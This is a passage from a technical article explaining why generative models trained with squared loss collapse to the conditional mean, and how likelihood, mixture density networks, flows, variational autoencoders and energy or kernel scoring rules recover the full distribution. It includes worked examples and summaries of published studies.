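Yang and colleagues also applied their method to records of 4,906 people from an Alzheimer's disease study, in which 40 to 50% of the values for body mass index, blood pressure and a depression scale were missing. They estimated which traits go with normal cognition at different levels of brain disease. The main findings agreed with those from MICE, an established imputation method. Discarding the incomplete records gave different answers for some traits, including a larger association with female sex. Both imputation methods used random draws, so this application provides no evidence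 about filling in the mean.

If the completed data serve only as input to another prediction, how the missing values were filled in matters less. *Imputation for prediction* (2024) found that large gains in imputation accuracy improved the final prediction only slightly, especially with flexible models. It left open whether random draws would do better than single predictions.

### A nonlinear model with an absent input

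Sometimes a model is used where one of its input variables isn't measured. Suppose the log-odds of recovery are −3 + 2A, where A is an unmeasured variable that is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Replacing A with its mean, 0, gives a recovery probability of 4.7%. The correct probability is the average of 26.9% and 0.7%, or 13.8%. The curvature formula adds 8.2 percentage points to the 4.7%, giving 12.9%, which is close to the correct value.

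In *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) set out to predict which patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital would leave hospital with good brain function. Their 9,755 US training records included the ambulance response time, the dose of adrenaline and the acidity of the blood. The registries in Singapore, Japan and Korea did not provide all of these, so the researchers treated all three as missing there.

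The method first fits a network to the US data that predicts the outcome from all the variables. A conditional generator then learns to produce the three missing variables from noise and the shared variables, such as age and heart rhythm. Because the missing variables may be distributed differently in Asia, the method then shifts the generator towards values that bring the predictions closest to zero, while keeping it within a fixed distance of the US distribution. The final prediction averages the first network's output over many draws, with a correction for that network's errors.

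The method reduced the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, by at least 45% in each country compared with the best of ten alternatives. The Brier score improved from 0.0437 to 0.0320 in Singapore but barely changed in Japan (0.0319 to 0.0315) and Korea (0.0363 to 0.0359). However, the method was worse at ranking patients. In Singapore, it gave a randomly chosen patient with a good outcome a higher probability than one with a poor outcome 78% of the time, compared with 84% for ordinary regression on the shared variables.

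None of the ten alternatives put the mean of the absent variables into the outcome model, so the study doesn't show how much the rest of their distribution contributed. Part of the gain may also come from the predictions shifting towards zero. Good outcomes were much rarer in the three Asian registries (3.1 to 4.2%) than in the US data (19.3%), so lower predictions were likely to be better calibrated. If the absent variables had followed the same conditional distribution in Asia as in the US, ordinary regression of the outcome on the shared variables would have been enough, because it automatically averages over the absent ones.

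### Repeated prediction

Many models predict one step ahead and then take their own output as the next input. Such a chain of predictions is called a rollout. Consider a system that follows

x′ = 0.9x + noise,

where the noise is standard normal and independent at each step. If the variance of x has settled at V, then V = 0.81V + 1, so V = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26. The system keeps fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about 2.3 and spends 19% of its time above 2.

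The best one-step prediction under squared loss is 0.9x. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input multiplies the state by 0.9 at every step. A rollout that starts at 10 is at 3.5 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty, and it stays near zero from then on.

This correctly forecasts the average at every step because the system is linear. But it is badly wrong as a simulation, since it contains no fluctuations and never crosses a threshold again.

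In a nonlinear system, feeding each predicted mean into the next step can make later means wrong too. Suppose the first step gives +1 or −1 with equal chance and the second step squares the result. The second state is always 1, but a rollout of means predicts 0 for both steps.

A model that samples correctly at each step restores the long-run variance, but small errors in each step affect the result. If the model's noise has only half the correct variance, the long-run variance is also halved, to 2.63. The noise must also be fresh at every step. If the model reuses one draw z throughout, the state settles at 10z, which has a variance of 100 across rollouts. Sampling also doesn't correct an error in the mean. If the model has learned a coefficient of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the long-run variance is 10.3, almost twice the true value. The same problems occur in weather models, which have far more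 dimensions.

### The price of a sample

The expansion of squared loss showed that an independent draw from the true conditional distribution has exactly twice the squared error of the conditional mean. Image researchers usually report squared error in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which a factor of two is about 3 dB. A model that samples perfectly from that distribution therefore scores about 3 dB worse than one that returns the blurred average.

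Averaging several samples removes most of this penalty. The mean of K perfect samples has a squared error 1 + 1/K times the minimum, or 1.1 times for ten samples. Yang and colleagues averaged ten imputations before computing their errors, which helps explain why their sampler stayed close to missForest on a measure that favours the mean.

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, describe this conflict in general terms for image restoration, where X is a damaged image and Y the original. Distortion is the average difference between the restored image and its original, by squared error or any other measure. Perceptual quality depends only on how closely the distribution of restored images matches that of natural ones. If the match is perfect, nobody can tell restored images from natural ones better than chance. Each permitted level of distortion has a best achievable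 perceptual quality, and near that limit, reducing distortion makes perceptual quality worse, and vice versa.

Changing the distortion measure does not remove the conflict. Blau and Michaeli give an example in which the original number is −1, 0 or +1 and is observed with added noise. The conditional mean can be anything between −1 and +1. Choosing the most probable value rules out the values in between, but if −1 and +1 have probability 0.4 each and the noise has variance 1, this rule never returns 0, although a fifth of the originals are 0. Blau and Michaeli also prove that when the damage loses information and a distortion measure has a single best restoration, that restoration cannot keep the right distribution under every small change to the problem.

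Perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, because sampling from the conditional distribution achieves that quality at exactly twice the minimum. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) extends this result to compressed images. A decoder can replace its best reconstruction with a random draw from the originals compatible with it, which doubles the squared error without using any more bits.

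Perfect perceptual quality can cost less than this, because it concerns restored images as a whole, not the range of possible originals for one damaged image. Suppose Y is standard normal and X is Y plus independent standard normal noise, a case that Blau and Michaeli use to plot the trade-off:

| Restoration | Standard deviation of the output | Squared error | Varies for a fixed X |
|---|---|---|---|
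| X/2, the conditional mean | 0.71 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.6X | 0.85 | 0.52 | No |
| X/√2 | 1 | 0.59 | No |
| Sample from the conditional distribution | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |

Multiplying X by 1/√2 gives outputs with exactly the distribution of the originals, with only 17% more squared error than the minimum. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) argues that sampling likewise produces more squared error than necessary in most practical restoration problems. Sampling has the lowest squared error of any method that matches the distribution of the originals if some parts of the original can be recovered exactly and the rest not at all. The coin toss is such a case, since X contains no information about it.

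The lower-error restoration still gives only one answer for each X, so it has collapsed as a conditional generator. It would be enough to make a photograph look natural, but it would not show a doctor which different originals could have produced a blurred scan. That requires the conditional distribution, and an independent sample from it always has twice the mean squared error of the conditional mean.

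### Uses for which the mean is right

The expected return of a portfolio is the weighted sum of the expected returns of its shares, however strongly they move together. An investor who cares only about expected return therefore needs only the mean return of each share, but one who also wants to limit losses needs the joint distribution of the returns. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, means are also enough if the goal is to choose the action with the highest expected total reward, since this requires only the mean total reward for each action.

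The mean is also the right prediction when a user needs a single number and the harm from an error grows with its square. Using a random sample instead would double the average harm.

When the outcome is nearly deterministic, the conditional variance is small and so is the error from using the mean. With a variance of 0.0001 and a curvature of 2, the error is 0.0001. The error can still be large for thresholds close to the mean and for long rollouts of systems in which the effects of past noise fade slowly. If 0.999 replaces 0.9 in the repeated-prediction example, the long-run variance is about 500 times the per-step noise variance, so a per-step variance of 0.0001 grows to 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.22.

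The mean is also enough for estimating the average effect of a treatment, which is the difference between two means. *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (Holovchak, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with effects on quantiles, such as the change for the worst-off tenth, which require the distribution.

Estimating an average effect can require more than means at an intermediate step. Holovchak and colleagues consider two treatments and an instrument, a variable that influences the outcome only through the treatments. The standard method predicts each treatment's mean from the instrument, then regresses the outcome on the two predictions. If the instrument takes only two values, the two predictions are linearly related, so the regression can't separate the treatments' effects. Using the full distributions can separate these effects if the instrument changes the shape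 of each treatment's distribution as well as its position, and if each treatment always rises or always falls with its own noise term.

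## Training by likelihood

In likelihood training, the model outputs a whole distribution, and the loss depends on how much probability that distribution gives to the recorded outcome. If q is the predicted distribution, the loss is the negative log-likelihood,

−log q(y | x).

q(y | x) is a probability when Y is discrete and a density when Y is continuous. A density can exceed 1, so the loss can be negative for continuous Y. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats.

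### The KL divergence

Let p be the true conditional distribution. Adding and subtracting log p inside the expected loss gives

E[−log q(Y | x)] = E[−log p(Y | x)] + E[log(p(Y | x) / q(Y | x))].

The first term is the entropy of p, which depends only on the data, like the irreducible error under squared loss. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q). It cannot be negative, because the logarithm is concave and so E[log(q/p)] ≤ log E[q/p] ≤ 0. It is zero only when q and p are the same distribution, so the negative log-likelihood is a strictly proper scoring rule. *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (Shao, Meng and Zhou, 2025) points out that the negative log-likelihood for discrete outcomes is also known as cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

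For the fair coin, predicting probability ½ for +1 gives an expected loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Predicting 0.9 gives 1.20 nats, which is 0.51 higher. Predicting +1 with certainty gives an infinite expected loss, because it assigns probability zero to −1, which occurs half the time.

In the running example, Y is exactly +1 or −1, so a density model can lower its loss without limit by placing ever narrower spikes on those two values. From here on, Y therefore includes added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and has a total variance of 1.01.

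### Squared loss assumes the spread

Suppose the predicted distribution is a Gaussian with mean μ(x) and a fixed variance σ². The loss is

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²).

Only the last term depends on the network, and it is the squared error times a constant. Minimising squared loss thus gives the same network as maximising a Gaussian likelihood whose spread the developer fixed in advance. (Absolute error corresponds in the same way to a Laplace distribution of fixed width.)

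Bishop (1994) showed in *Mixture Density Networks* that the best fixed variance is the mean squared error that remains after training. A developer can turn any squared-loss network into a sampler by adding Gaussian noise of that variance to its output, although only the centre of the output distribution then changes with the input. Bishop notes that least squares gives the same result for a Gaussian as for any other distribution with the same conditional mean and overall variance. In the running example, only 29% of samples drawn with this added noise land within 0.3 of +1 or −1, compared with 99.7% of real outcomes.

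### Predicting the variance

The simplest way to let the predicted spread vary with the input is to give the network a second output, the variance σ²(x). The loss is lowest when μ(x) is the conditional mean and σ²(x) is the conditional variance, so the model learns where outcomes vary more. *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels* (Franzoni, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several outputs. Its network predicts the means of five cloud properties from six satellite channels and the viewing geometry, along with a full covariance matrix, which describes how the errors vary together. The network was trained on about 25 million simulated cloud columns, and its predicted uncertainties were reliable at the level of one standard deviation on simulated test data.

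A predicted variance can disrupt the learning of the mean. The gradient of the loss with respect to μ is

(μ − y) / σ²,

which is the squared-loss gradient divided by the predicted variance. Records with a high predicted variance therefore have less influence on the mean. That is sensible if the outcomes there are truly noisy. But early in training the variance is also high wherever the network has not yet learned the mean, and the division then slows learning where the network most needs it.

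*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. With squared loss, the network fitted the wave in about 100,000 updates. When it also predicted the variance, its fit to part of the wave was still a nearly flat line after 10 million. A flat line through the wave has a mean squared error of about 0.08, against 0.0001 in the well-fitted part, so records in the fitted part count about 800 times as much. On a data set of sliding objects, the network assigned high variance to the fraction of records that captured non-trivial physical interactions, and largely ignored them.

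Their remedy, called β-NLL, multiplies each record's loss by σ²ᵝ and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. Setting β = 0 leaves the loss unchanged, and setting β = 1 gives the mean the same gradient as under squared loss. Seitzer and colleagues found that β = 0.5 was generally the best compromise. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) uses squared loss to train the mean and the shared layers, and uses the likelihood to train only the variance output. A third remedy, which *CAAL* (2026) includes in its comparison on atmospheric data, has the network predict the Gaussian's natural parameters, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), instead of μ and σ².

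It is less clear how often the problem occurs in practice. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained networks on molecular properties, the ages of people in face images, and tabular data. Networks trained with the plain likelihood predicted the mean about as accurately as those trained with squared loss or the remedies. The researchers suspect that some earlier studies stopped training when the likelihood on held-out data was best, before the network had finished learning the mean.

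Jordahn and colleagues did see the opposite failure. A large network can memorise the training outcomes, which reduces its errors to zero and lets the predicted variances shrink towards zero too. The model is then severely overconfident on new data. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues prove in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) that the loss has no finite minimum for a fully flexible model, and that penalising the complexity of only the mean or only the variance does not fix this, so both need a penalty.

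Jordahn and colleagues instead train a network to predict the mean with squared loss, freeze it, and then fit the variance on held-out records. For one molecular energy, replacing a constant variance with the fitted one lowered the negative log-likelihood from −2.85 to −3.46 without changing the predicted means. For a related energy, fitting the variance on 200 held-out records was enough to beat the networks that had learned mean and variance together.

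The method estimates the variance from the network's intermediate layers, because training on squared loss can remove the necessary information from the last one. Suppose one input variable affects only the mean of the outcome and another affects only its spread. Keeping the second variable does not reduce the squared loss, so the network may discard it. The network then loses the information about which inputs have more variable outcomes, in addition to averaging out the variation itself.

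None of this helps with the coin toss, whose variance is 1.01 at every x. The best single Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1.01, whether or not the network predicts the variance.

### Mixture density networks

Bishop's own solution was to let the network output several Gaussians and their probabilities:

q(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) · N(y; μₖ(x), σₖ²(x)).

Here N(y; μ, σ²) is the Gaussian density at y. The probabilities πₖ come from a softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. An exponential keeps the widths positive. To sample, a program picks component k with probability πₖ and draws from its Gaussian. With enough components, the mixture can approximate any density as closely as desired.

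Two components are enough for the running example:

| Predicted distribution | Expected loss (nats) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1.01 | 1.42 | 1.61 |
| Peaks at +1 and −1, width 0.1, probability ½ each | −0.19 | 0 |
| The same peaks, probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| One peak at +1, width 0.1 | 99.1 | 99.3 |

With likelihood training, unlike with squared loss, the true distribution has the lowest loss, well below the single Gaussian's. Giving the two peaks the wrong probabilities also raises the loss.

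Training does not always find this optimum. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, used data in which Y follows one of two mirror-image sine waves with equal chance. A two-component network trained by plain likelihood often covered both waves with a single wide Gaussian. They measured this by the entropy of the component probabilities, which is 0.69 if the network uses both components equally and 0 if it uses only one. Over five runs at each of three learning rates, the averages were between 0.41 and 0.56. (They call this mode collapse, but unlike in adversarial training, the wide Gaussian still covers both outcomes.)

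The cause is again partly the division by σ², which gives a wide component small gradients and so makes it hard to move to one peak. Chen and colleagues rescale each component's gradient, which among other things multiplies the step for its mean by its variance. This raised the entropy to 0.69 at every learning rate. With a single component, their method is β-NLL with β = 1.

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes mixture density networks as notoriously unstable, and developers use safeguards. *Deep Learning Framework for Enhanced Neutrino Reconstruction of Single-line Events* (2025) adds 0.00001 to the predicted width so that it cannot reach zero. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), which models human driving with 15 components, adds penalties for uneven use of the components and for overlap between them. Such penalties can keep components from going unused, but once they are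 added, the loss is no longer guaranteed to be lowest at the true distribution.

Mixtures remain competitive with newer methods on small problems. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, recommend them when the output has up to about 20 numbers and there are fewer than 10,000 training records. On scientific problems with several valid answers, their mixture networks matched or beat flow matching when data were scarce. In one of these problems, an object can end up at any of three attracting bodies, and the network used one component for each.

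### Bins, sequences and invertible maps

A model can also avoid Gaussians by dividing the range of Y into bins and predicting a probability for each. With bins 0.1 wide, the best possible loss in the running example is −0.15, only 0.04 above the minimum. The model can represent any number of peaks, but it loses all detail within a bin. The number of bins also grows exponentially with the number of components of Y, so ten components with 100 bins each would need 10²⁰ probabilities.

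Autoregressive factorisation removes this explosion by predicting the components one at a time, each given the ones before it:

q(y₁, …, y_d | x) = q(y₁ | x) · q(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · q(y_d | x, y₁, …, y_{d−1}).

The negative log-likelihood is then a sum of d ordinary losses, and it is lowest only when every factor is correct. For the ten numbers that always agree, the first adds 0.69 nats to the loss and the other nine add nothing, because the first determines them. A model that predicts each number separately has a loss of 6.93 nats. The factorisation makes sampling slow, because each component can be sampled only after the previous one.

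Image generators often combine the two ideas by replacing patches of an image with entries from a fixed list and predicting these entries in sequence. Shao and colleagues point out that this replacement loses detail, which limits image quality even when the predictor is perfect. They describe an alternative, GIVT, which represents the image with continuous numbers and predicts a Gaussian mixture at each step.

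A normalising flow is a generator with a noise input whose likelihood is easy to compute. Its function G(x, z) is invertible in z, so each outcome y comes from exactly one noise value z. In one dimension,

−log q(y | x) = −log p(z) + log |dG/dz|.

For the simple generator G = b + uZ, with u positive and Z standard normal, the negative log-likelihood is (y − b)²/(2u²) + log u plus a constant. As u approaches zero, the first term grows without limit. The negative log-likelihood is minimized at u² = 1.01, whereas squared loss drives u to zero. During training, the program computes z from the recorded outcome rather than drawing it independently, so the noise carries information about Y.

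Invertible maps, like other continuous functions of the noise, cannot easily jump between separate peaks. Guilhoto and colleagues describe the thin bridges of probability that these maps leave between the peaks. In the running example, the exact map would need a slope of about 5 × 10²⁰ at z = 0, and a trained network's slope is gentler.

### Why classifiers and language models do not collapse

An image classifier trained with squared loss also learns a conditional mean, but it preserves the distribution because its targets are one-hot. A one-hot target is a list with one number per class, 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. As Bishop noted, the mean of this target is the list of class probabilities, which is the entire conditional distribution.

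Let e(Y) be the one-hot target, p the true probabilities and q the predicted ones. The expected squared error is

E‖q − e(Y)‖² = ‖q − p‖² + 1 − ‖p‖²,

which is lowest only at q = p. This is the Brier score for any number of classes, and it is strictly proper. The network itself is still deterministic. The randomness comes from a separate program that draws a class from the predicted probabilities.

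A language model works the same way. It predicts a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word), the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the model predicts the next token given that draw. If a developer added a noise input to such a model, training would still favour ignoring it, but the text would vary because of the random draws.

Whether the mean of the target determines the probabilities therefore depends on which values the target can take. If a fair coin is coded as (1, 0) or (0, 1), the mean is (½, ½), which lists the probabilities directly. If it is coded as +1 or −1, the mean is 0, which also determines the probabilities if we know that no other values are possible. If 0 is also possible, a mean of 0 could come from a fair coin or from a Y that is always 0.

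The same ambiguity arises when language systems represent tokens as vectors. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) studies a model that predicts token probabilities and averages the token vectors using those probabilities as weights. Different probabilities can give the same average vector, and therefore the same squared error on the vector. In the paper's example, two predictions have the same vector error, but one has about twice the Brier score of the other. When the same pretrained models were trained further, training with the Brier score gave more plausible text on two data sets, as scored by another language model, than training with vector error or cross-entropy. Flow matching nevertheless needs only the average vector at each step.

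Squared loss can learn a continuous density, given suitable targets. FlexCode and DeepCDE, two methods that Chin and colleagues review, represent the density as a weighted sum of fixed functions φⱼ(y), such as cosines. If these functions are orthonormal, each function's weight is E[φⱼ(Y) | X = x], a conditional mean that ordinary regression can estimate. The sum can include only finitely many functions, and the estimated density can be negative in places, so it often needs correcting.

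### The likelihood of a generator with a noise input

Computing the likelihood under a general generator G(X, Z) requires finding every value of the noise Z that produces the recorded outcome Y, and an ordinary network provides no way to do this. If Z has fewer components than Y, the generator's outputs cover only a lower-dimensional surface in the space of outcomes, and a recorded outcome will almost always lie off that surface.

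Adding a little normal noise of width s to the output gives every outcome a positive density:

q(y | x) = E_Z[N(y; G(x, Z), s²)].

The likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of this average. If one instead averages the logarithms over Z, the result is squared loss again, apart from constants. With s = 0.1, the order makes all the difference in the running example:

| Generator | Average of the log losses | Log loss of the average density |
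|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| +1 or −1 with equal chance | 99.1 | −0.19 |

If the logarithm is taken inside the average over draws, each draw has to match the recorded outcome on its own, so the collapsed generator scores better. The correct generator scores better when the logarithm is taken after averaging, because only some of the draws need to match.

The average is easy to estimate for one coin, since half the draws match, but for 100 independent coins only about one draw in 10³⁰ matches all of them. With a feasible number of draws, the nearest one dominates the estimate, and the loss behaves much like a best-of-K loss.

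### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder avoids this search by inferring the noise from the target. In its conditional form, a second network, the encoder, receives x and y and outputs a distribution r(z | x, y) over noise values that could have produced y. The generator, here called the decoder, then tries to reconstruct y from x and a draw from r. The loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood:

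−log q(y | x) ≤ E_r[−log N(y; G(x, Z), s²)] + KL(r(z | x, y) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is a squared error up to constants, but its noise depends on the target, so the argument for collapse does not apply. The second term is the penalty that keeps the inferred noise close to the sampling distribution p(z). The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from r to the model's exact distribution of z given x and y. Chen and colleagues apply the same identity to mixture density networks, where z is the component's index and a short formula gives its exact distribution.

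In the running example, let z be a fair coin. The encoder can set z from the sign of y, and the decoder can return +1 or −1 accordingly. With s = 0.1, the reconstruction term is −0.88 nats and the KL term is log 2, or 0.69. They sum to −0.19, which is the true minimum.

The encoder can also ignore y and always output p(z), which is called posterior collapse. The KL term is then zero, the noise z is independent of the target, and the decoder's best output is the conditional mean. If the decoder can learn its own width s, the loss in this state is 1.42. Using z lowers the total loss here, since it adds 0.69 nats to the KL term but reduces the reconstruction loss by 2.31.

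With a fixed width, it may not be. Suppose the decoder returns +a or −a depending on z, and ignore the small noise in Y. The best a satisfies

a = tanh(a / s²).

For s = 0.5, a is almost exactly 1. For s = 0.9 it is 0.70, and for s = 1 or more the only solution is 0, because the assumed noise then accounts for all the variance in Y. A developer who adds half the squared error to the KL term has implicitly chosen s = 1, so the optimal model for this coin does not use z. Letting the model learn s or giving the KL term a smaller weight avoids this. Many developers also start with a KL weight near zero and raise it gradually, because an untrained decoder does not use z, so only the KL term affects the encoder at that stage.

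A powerful decoder can also make z unnecessary. If the decoder is itself a two-component mixture, it reaches −0.19 without using z. Its samples are correct as long as the program draws them from the decoder's distribution. A program that returns only the decoder's mean outputs 0 every time.

### When the family is too small

A likelihood model can output only the distributions that its form allows. If the true distribution p is not among them, training finds the distribution q that is closest in KL divergence. KL(p‖q) is very large when q gives almost no probability to outcomes that do occur, so the fitted distribution tends to cover all the outcomes and much of the space between them. For example, the single Gaussian fitted to the coin toss has its highest density at 0, where outcomes almost never occur.

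Reversing the divergence changes the answer. KL(q‖p) penalises a model for producing outcomes that do not occur in reality:

| Single Gaussian | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1.01 | 1.61 | 18.2 |
| Mean +1, width 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.69 |

Likelihood training favours the wide Gaussian, while the reversed divergence favours a Gaussian that produces realistic values but misses half the outcomes. Zhou and colleagues' conditional sampler, which Chin and colleagues include in their comparison, minimises the reversed divergence. Its generator has no computable density, so a second network uses samples to estimate the ratio between the generator's density and the true density. If the generator can represent the true distribution, both divergences have the same minimum.

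A model can cover every outcome and still produce mostly bad samples. Suppose it draws from the true distribution 1% of the time and produces junk otherwise. Its density is at least 1% of the true density everywhere, so its expected loss is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, above the minimum. That excess is large when the model predicts a single number, but it can be hard to detect for images. When Chen and colleagues trained mixture networks on small pictures of handwritten digits, the loss varied by about 100 nats between repeated runs of the same method.

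## Training by energy score and other sample-based scoring rules

Drawing samples from a generator with a noise input is easy, even when its likelihood is out of reach, and the energy score needs only samples. Let Z and Z′ be independent noise draws, and write G = G(X, Z) and G′ = G(X, Z′) for the two outputs at the same input. The energy loss is

E|Y − G|^α − ½ E|G − G′|^α.

The bars stand for ordinary distance, and the exponent α lies between 0 and 2. Most developers use 1. The distance term, E|Y − G|^α, is low when draws land near the recorded outcome. The spread term, ½E|G − G′|^α, enters with a minus sign, so draws that differ from one another lower the loss. A collapsed generator has a spread term of zero. (Some papers double the loss or reverse its sign, which doesn't change the best generator.)

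With one recorded outcome y and two draws g₁ and g₂, the estimate of the loss is

½|y − g₁|^α + ½|y − g₂|^α − ½|g₁ − g₂|^α.

Averaged over the noise, this equals the energy loss exactly. The training loop is short:

1. Take a batch of recorded pairs (x, y).
2. For each pair, draw two independent noise values z₁ and z₂.
3. Run the network on (x, z₁) and on (x, z₂) to get g₁ and g₂.
4. Compute the two-sample estimate and average it over the batch.
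5. Differentiate the average through both outputs and update the weights.

The only additions to squared-loss training are the second draw and the spread term. The network doesn't have to be invertible, and training requires no encoder or adversary.

When Y is a single number and α = 1, the two-sample estimate is the distance from y to the interval between g₁ and g₂. If the draws lie on either side of the outcome, the loss is zero and neither draw moves. If both lie on the same side, only the nearer one moves towards the outcome. A best-of-two loss, by contrast, always pulls the nearer draw towards the outcome, which is why it turned the coin toss into a uniform distribution. Spreading the draws very widely doesn't keep the energy loss low, because two draws often land on the same side of the outcome and far from it.

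### Exponent 2 fixes only the mean

At α = 2 the distance term is the expected squared loss, which splits into the variance of Y, the systematic error and the variance of the output. Two independent draws from the same distribution have an average squared difference of twice its variance, so

½ E[(G − G′)²] = E[Var(G | X)].

The spread term therefore cancels the variance penalty exactly, leaving

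E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(m(X) − g(X))²].

At α = 2, the loss no longer penalizes the model for using its noise input, but it doesn't reward the model for using it correctly either, because any distribution with the right mean is optimal. The two-sample estimate simplifies to (y − g₁)(y − g₂), whose average over independent draws is (y − g(x))², the squared error of the distribution's mean. This scoring rule is proper but not strictly proper.

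For exponents between 0 and 2, only the true distribution minimises the loss. To see why, write a power of a number u as a mixture of waves:

|u|^α = c ∫ (1 − cos(tu)) t^(−1−α) dt,

where t runs from 0 to infinity and c is a positive constant that depends on α. Substituting this into the energy loss turns it into a weighted sum over all frequencies t, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the generator. At each frequency, the sum contains the squared difference between the averages of cos(tG) and cos(tY), and the same for the sines. Two distributions that agree on all these averages are identical. As α approaches 2, the weight concentrates on frequencies near zero, where the averages reveal only the mean. The argument for vectors is the same, with waves in every direction.

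### The coin toss at exponent 1

| Generator | Mean distance to outcome | Mean distance between draws | Loss at α = 1 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +½ or −½ with equal chance | 1 | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
| Uniform between −1 and +1 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅔ | 1 |
| +1 or −1 with equal chance | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| +1 nine times out of ten, otherwise −1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| +2 or −2 with equal chance | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
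| Always +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At exponent 1, the collapsed generator scores 1 and the true distribution scores ½. A generator that returns +a or −a with equal chance scores 1 − a/2 for a up to 1 and a/2 beyond that. The slope is −½ from a = 0 to a = 1, so training pushes the outputs apart at a steady rate until they reach the real outcomes. Every generator whose outputs stay between −1 and +1 has a mean distance of 1 to the outcome, which is why absolute error could not distinguish between them. The spread term favours the fair coin because its draws are further apart on average than those of any other distribution on that interval.

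When a model matches the true distribution, its draws are as far from the outcome, on average, as they are from each other. Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues (2026), in *EnScale*, use this to check a model that turns coarse global climate simulations into detailed regional ones. They point out that equality doesn't prove the model correct. The +2 or −2 generator in the table passes the check even though its loss is twice the minimum. A weather model that drew a random day from the archive, regardless of its input, would also pass.

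### CRPS and the missing second outcome

For a single number and α = 1, the energy loss is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F is the predicted cumulative distribution function and y the outcome, it equals

∫ (F(t) − 1[y ≤ t])² dt,

where 1[y ≤ t] is 1 if y is at most t and 0 otherwise. For each threshold t, the integrand is the Brier score of the forecast that Y will be at most t. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds. Averaging over the true distribution F_Y gives

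∫ (F(t) − F_Y(t))² dt + ∫ F_Y(t)(1 − F_Y(t)) dt.

Only the integral on the left depends on the forecast, and it is zero only for the true distribution. In the running example, the integral on the right is ½. The constant output 0 adds another ½, because its distribution function differs from the true one by ½ everywhere between −1 and +1.

The corresponding result for vectors uses the energy distance,

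2E|Y − G| − E|G − G′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where Y′ is a second, independent outcome for the same X. The expected energy loss exceeds its minimum by half this distance. Nobody has recorded Y′, but the term that contains it doesn't involve the generator, so training can leave it out. That is why one outcome per input is enough.

### Few draws and the weight on the spread

Averaging the distances between all m draws for a record gives a value that is too small by a factor of (m − 1)/m if the average includes each draw's distance to itself, which is always zero. The fair estimator divides the sum of the distances by m(m − 1), the number of ordered pairs of different draws, and is correct on average for any m ≥ 2.

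The unfair version amounts to giving the spread term a weight w below 1, such as ½ for two draws and 0.9 for ten. Its effect on a single-number outcome at α = 1 follows from minimising the loss separately at each threshold:

F(t) = ½ + (F_Y(t) − ½)/w, cut off at 0 and 1.

This is the distribution of Y restricted to its middle share w. With w = ½, the generator produces only values between the quartiles, and for a standard normal outcome its samples have a standard deviation of 0.38. With w = 0.9, the standard deviation is still only 0.79. With w = 0, the generator always produces the median.

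The mistake doesn't show up with a fair coin, because the middle half of its distribution is still a fair coin. But for a coin that lands on +1 nine times out of ten, a weight of 0.9 reduces the probability of −1 from 10% to 5.6%, and any weight of 0.8 or less reduces it to zero.

A weight above 1 is worse because the loss then has no minimum. With w = 1.1, for example, a generator can send one draw in eleven to +M or −M, with equal chance, and keep the rest near the real outcomes. For large M, these stray draws lower the loss by about 0.0045M, so training can keep reducing the loss by increasing M.

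Shao and colleagues warn of this in their work on EAR, an image generator they train with the energy loss. They deliberately set the weight slightly below 1, at 0.99, for the last 50 of 800 passes through the data, which improves the pictures but makes them somewhat less varied.

### Kernel scores and maximum mean discrepancy

The energy score belongs to a larger family. A kernel k(u, v) measures how similar two outcomes are, and the kernel score of a generator is

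½ E[k(G, G′)] − E[k(G, y)].

The kernel score uses a similarity function, the kernel, to reward draws that resemble the outcome and penalise draws that resemble each other. Its expected value exceeds the minimum by half the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, here the model's and the true one. Using minus the distance as the kernel gives the energy loss at α = 1.

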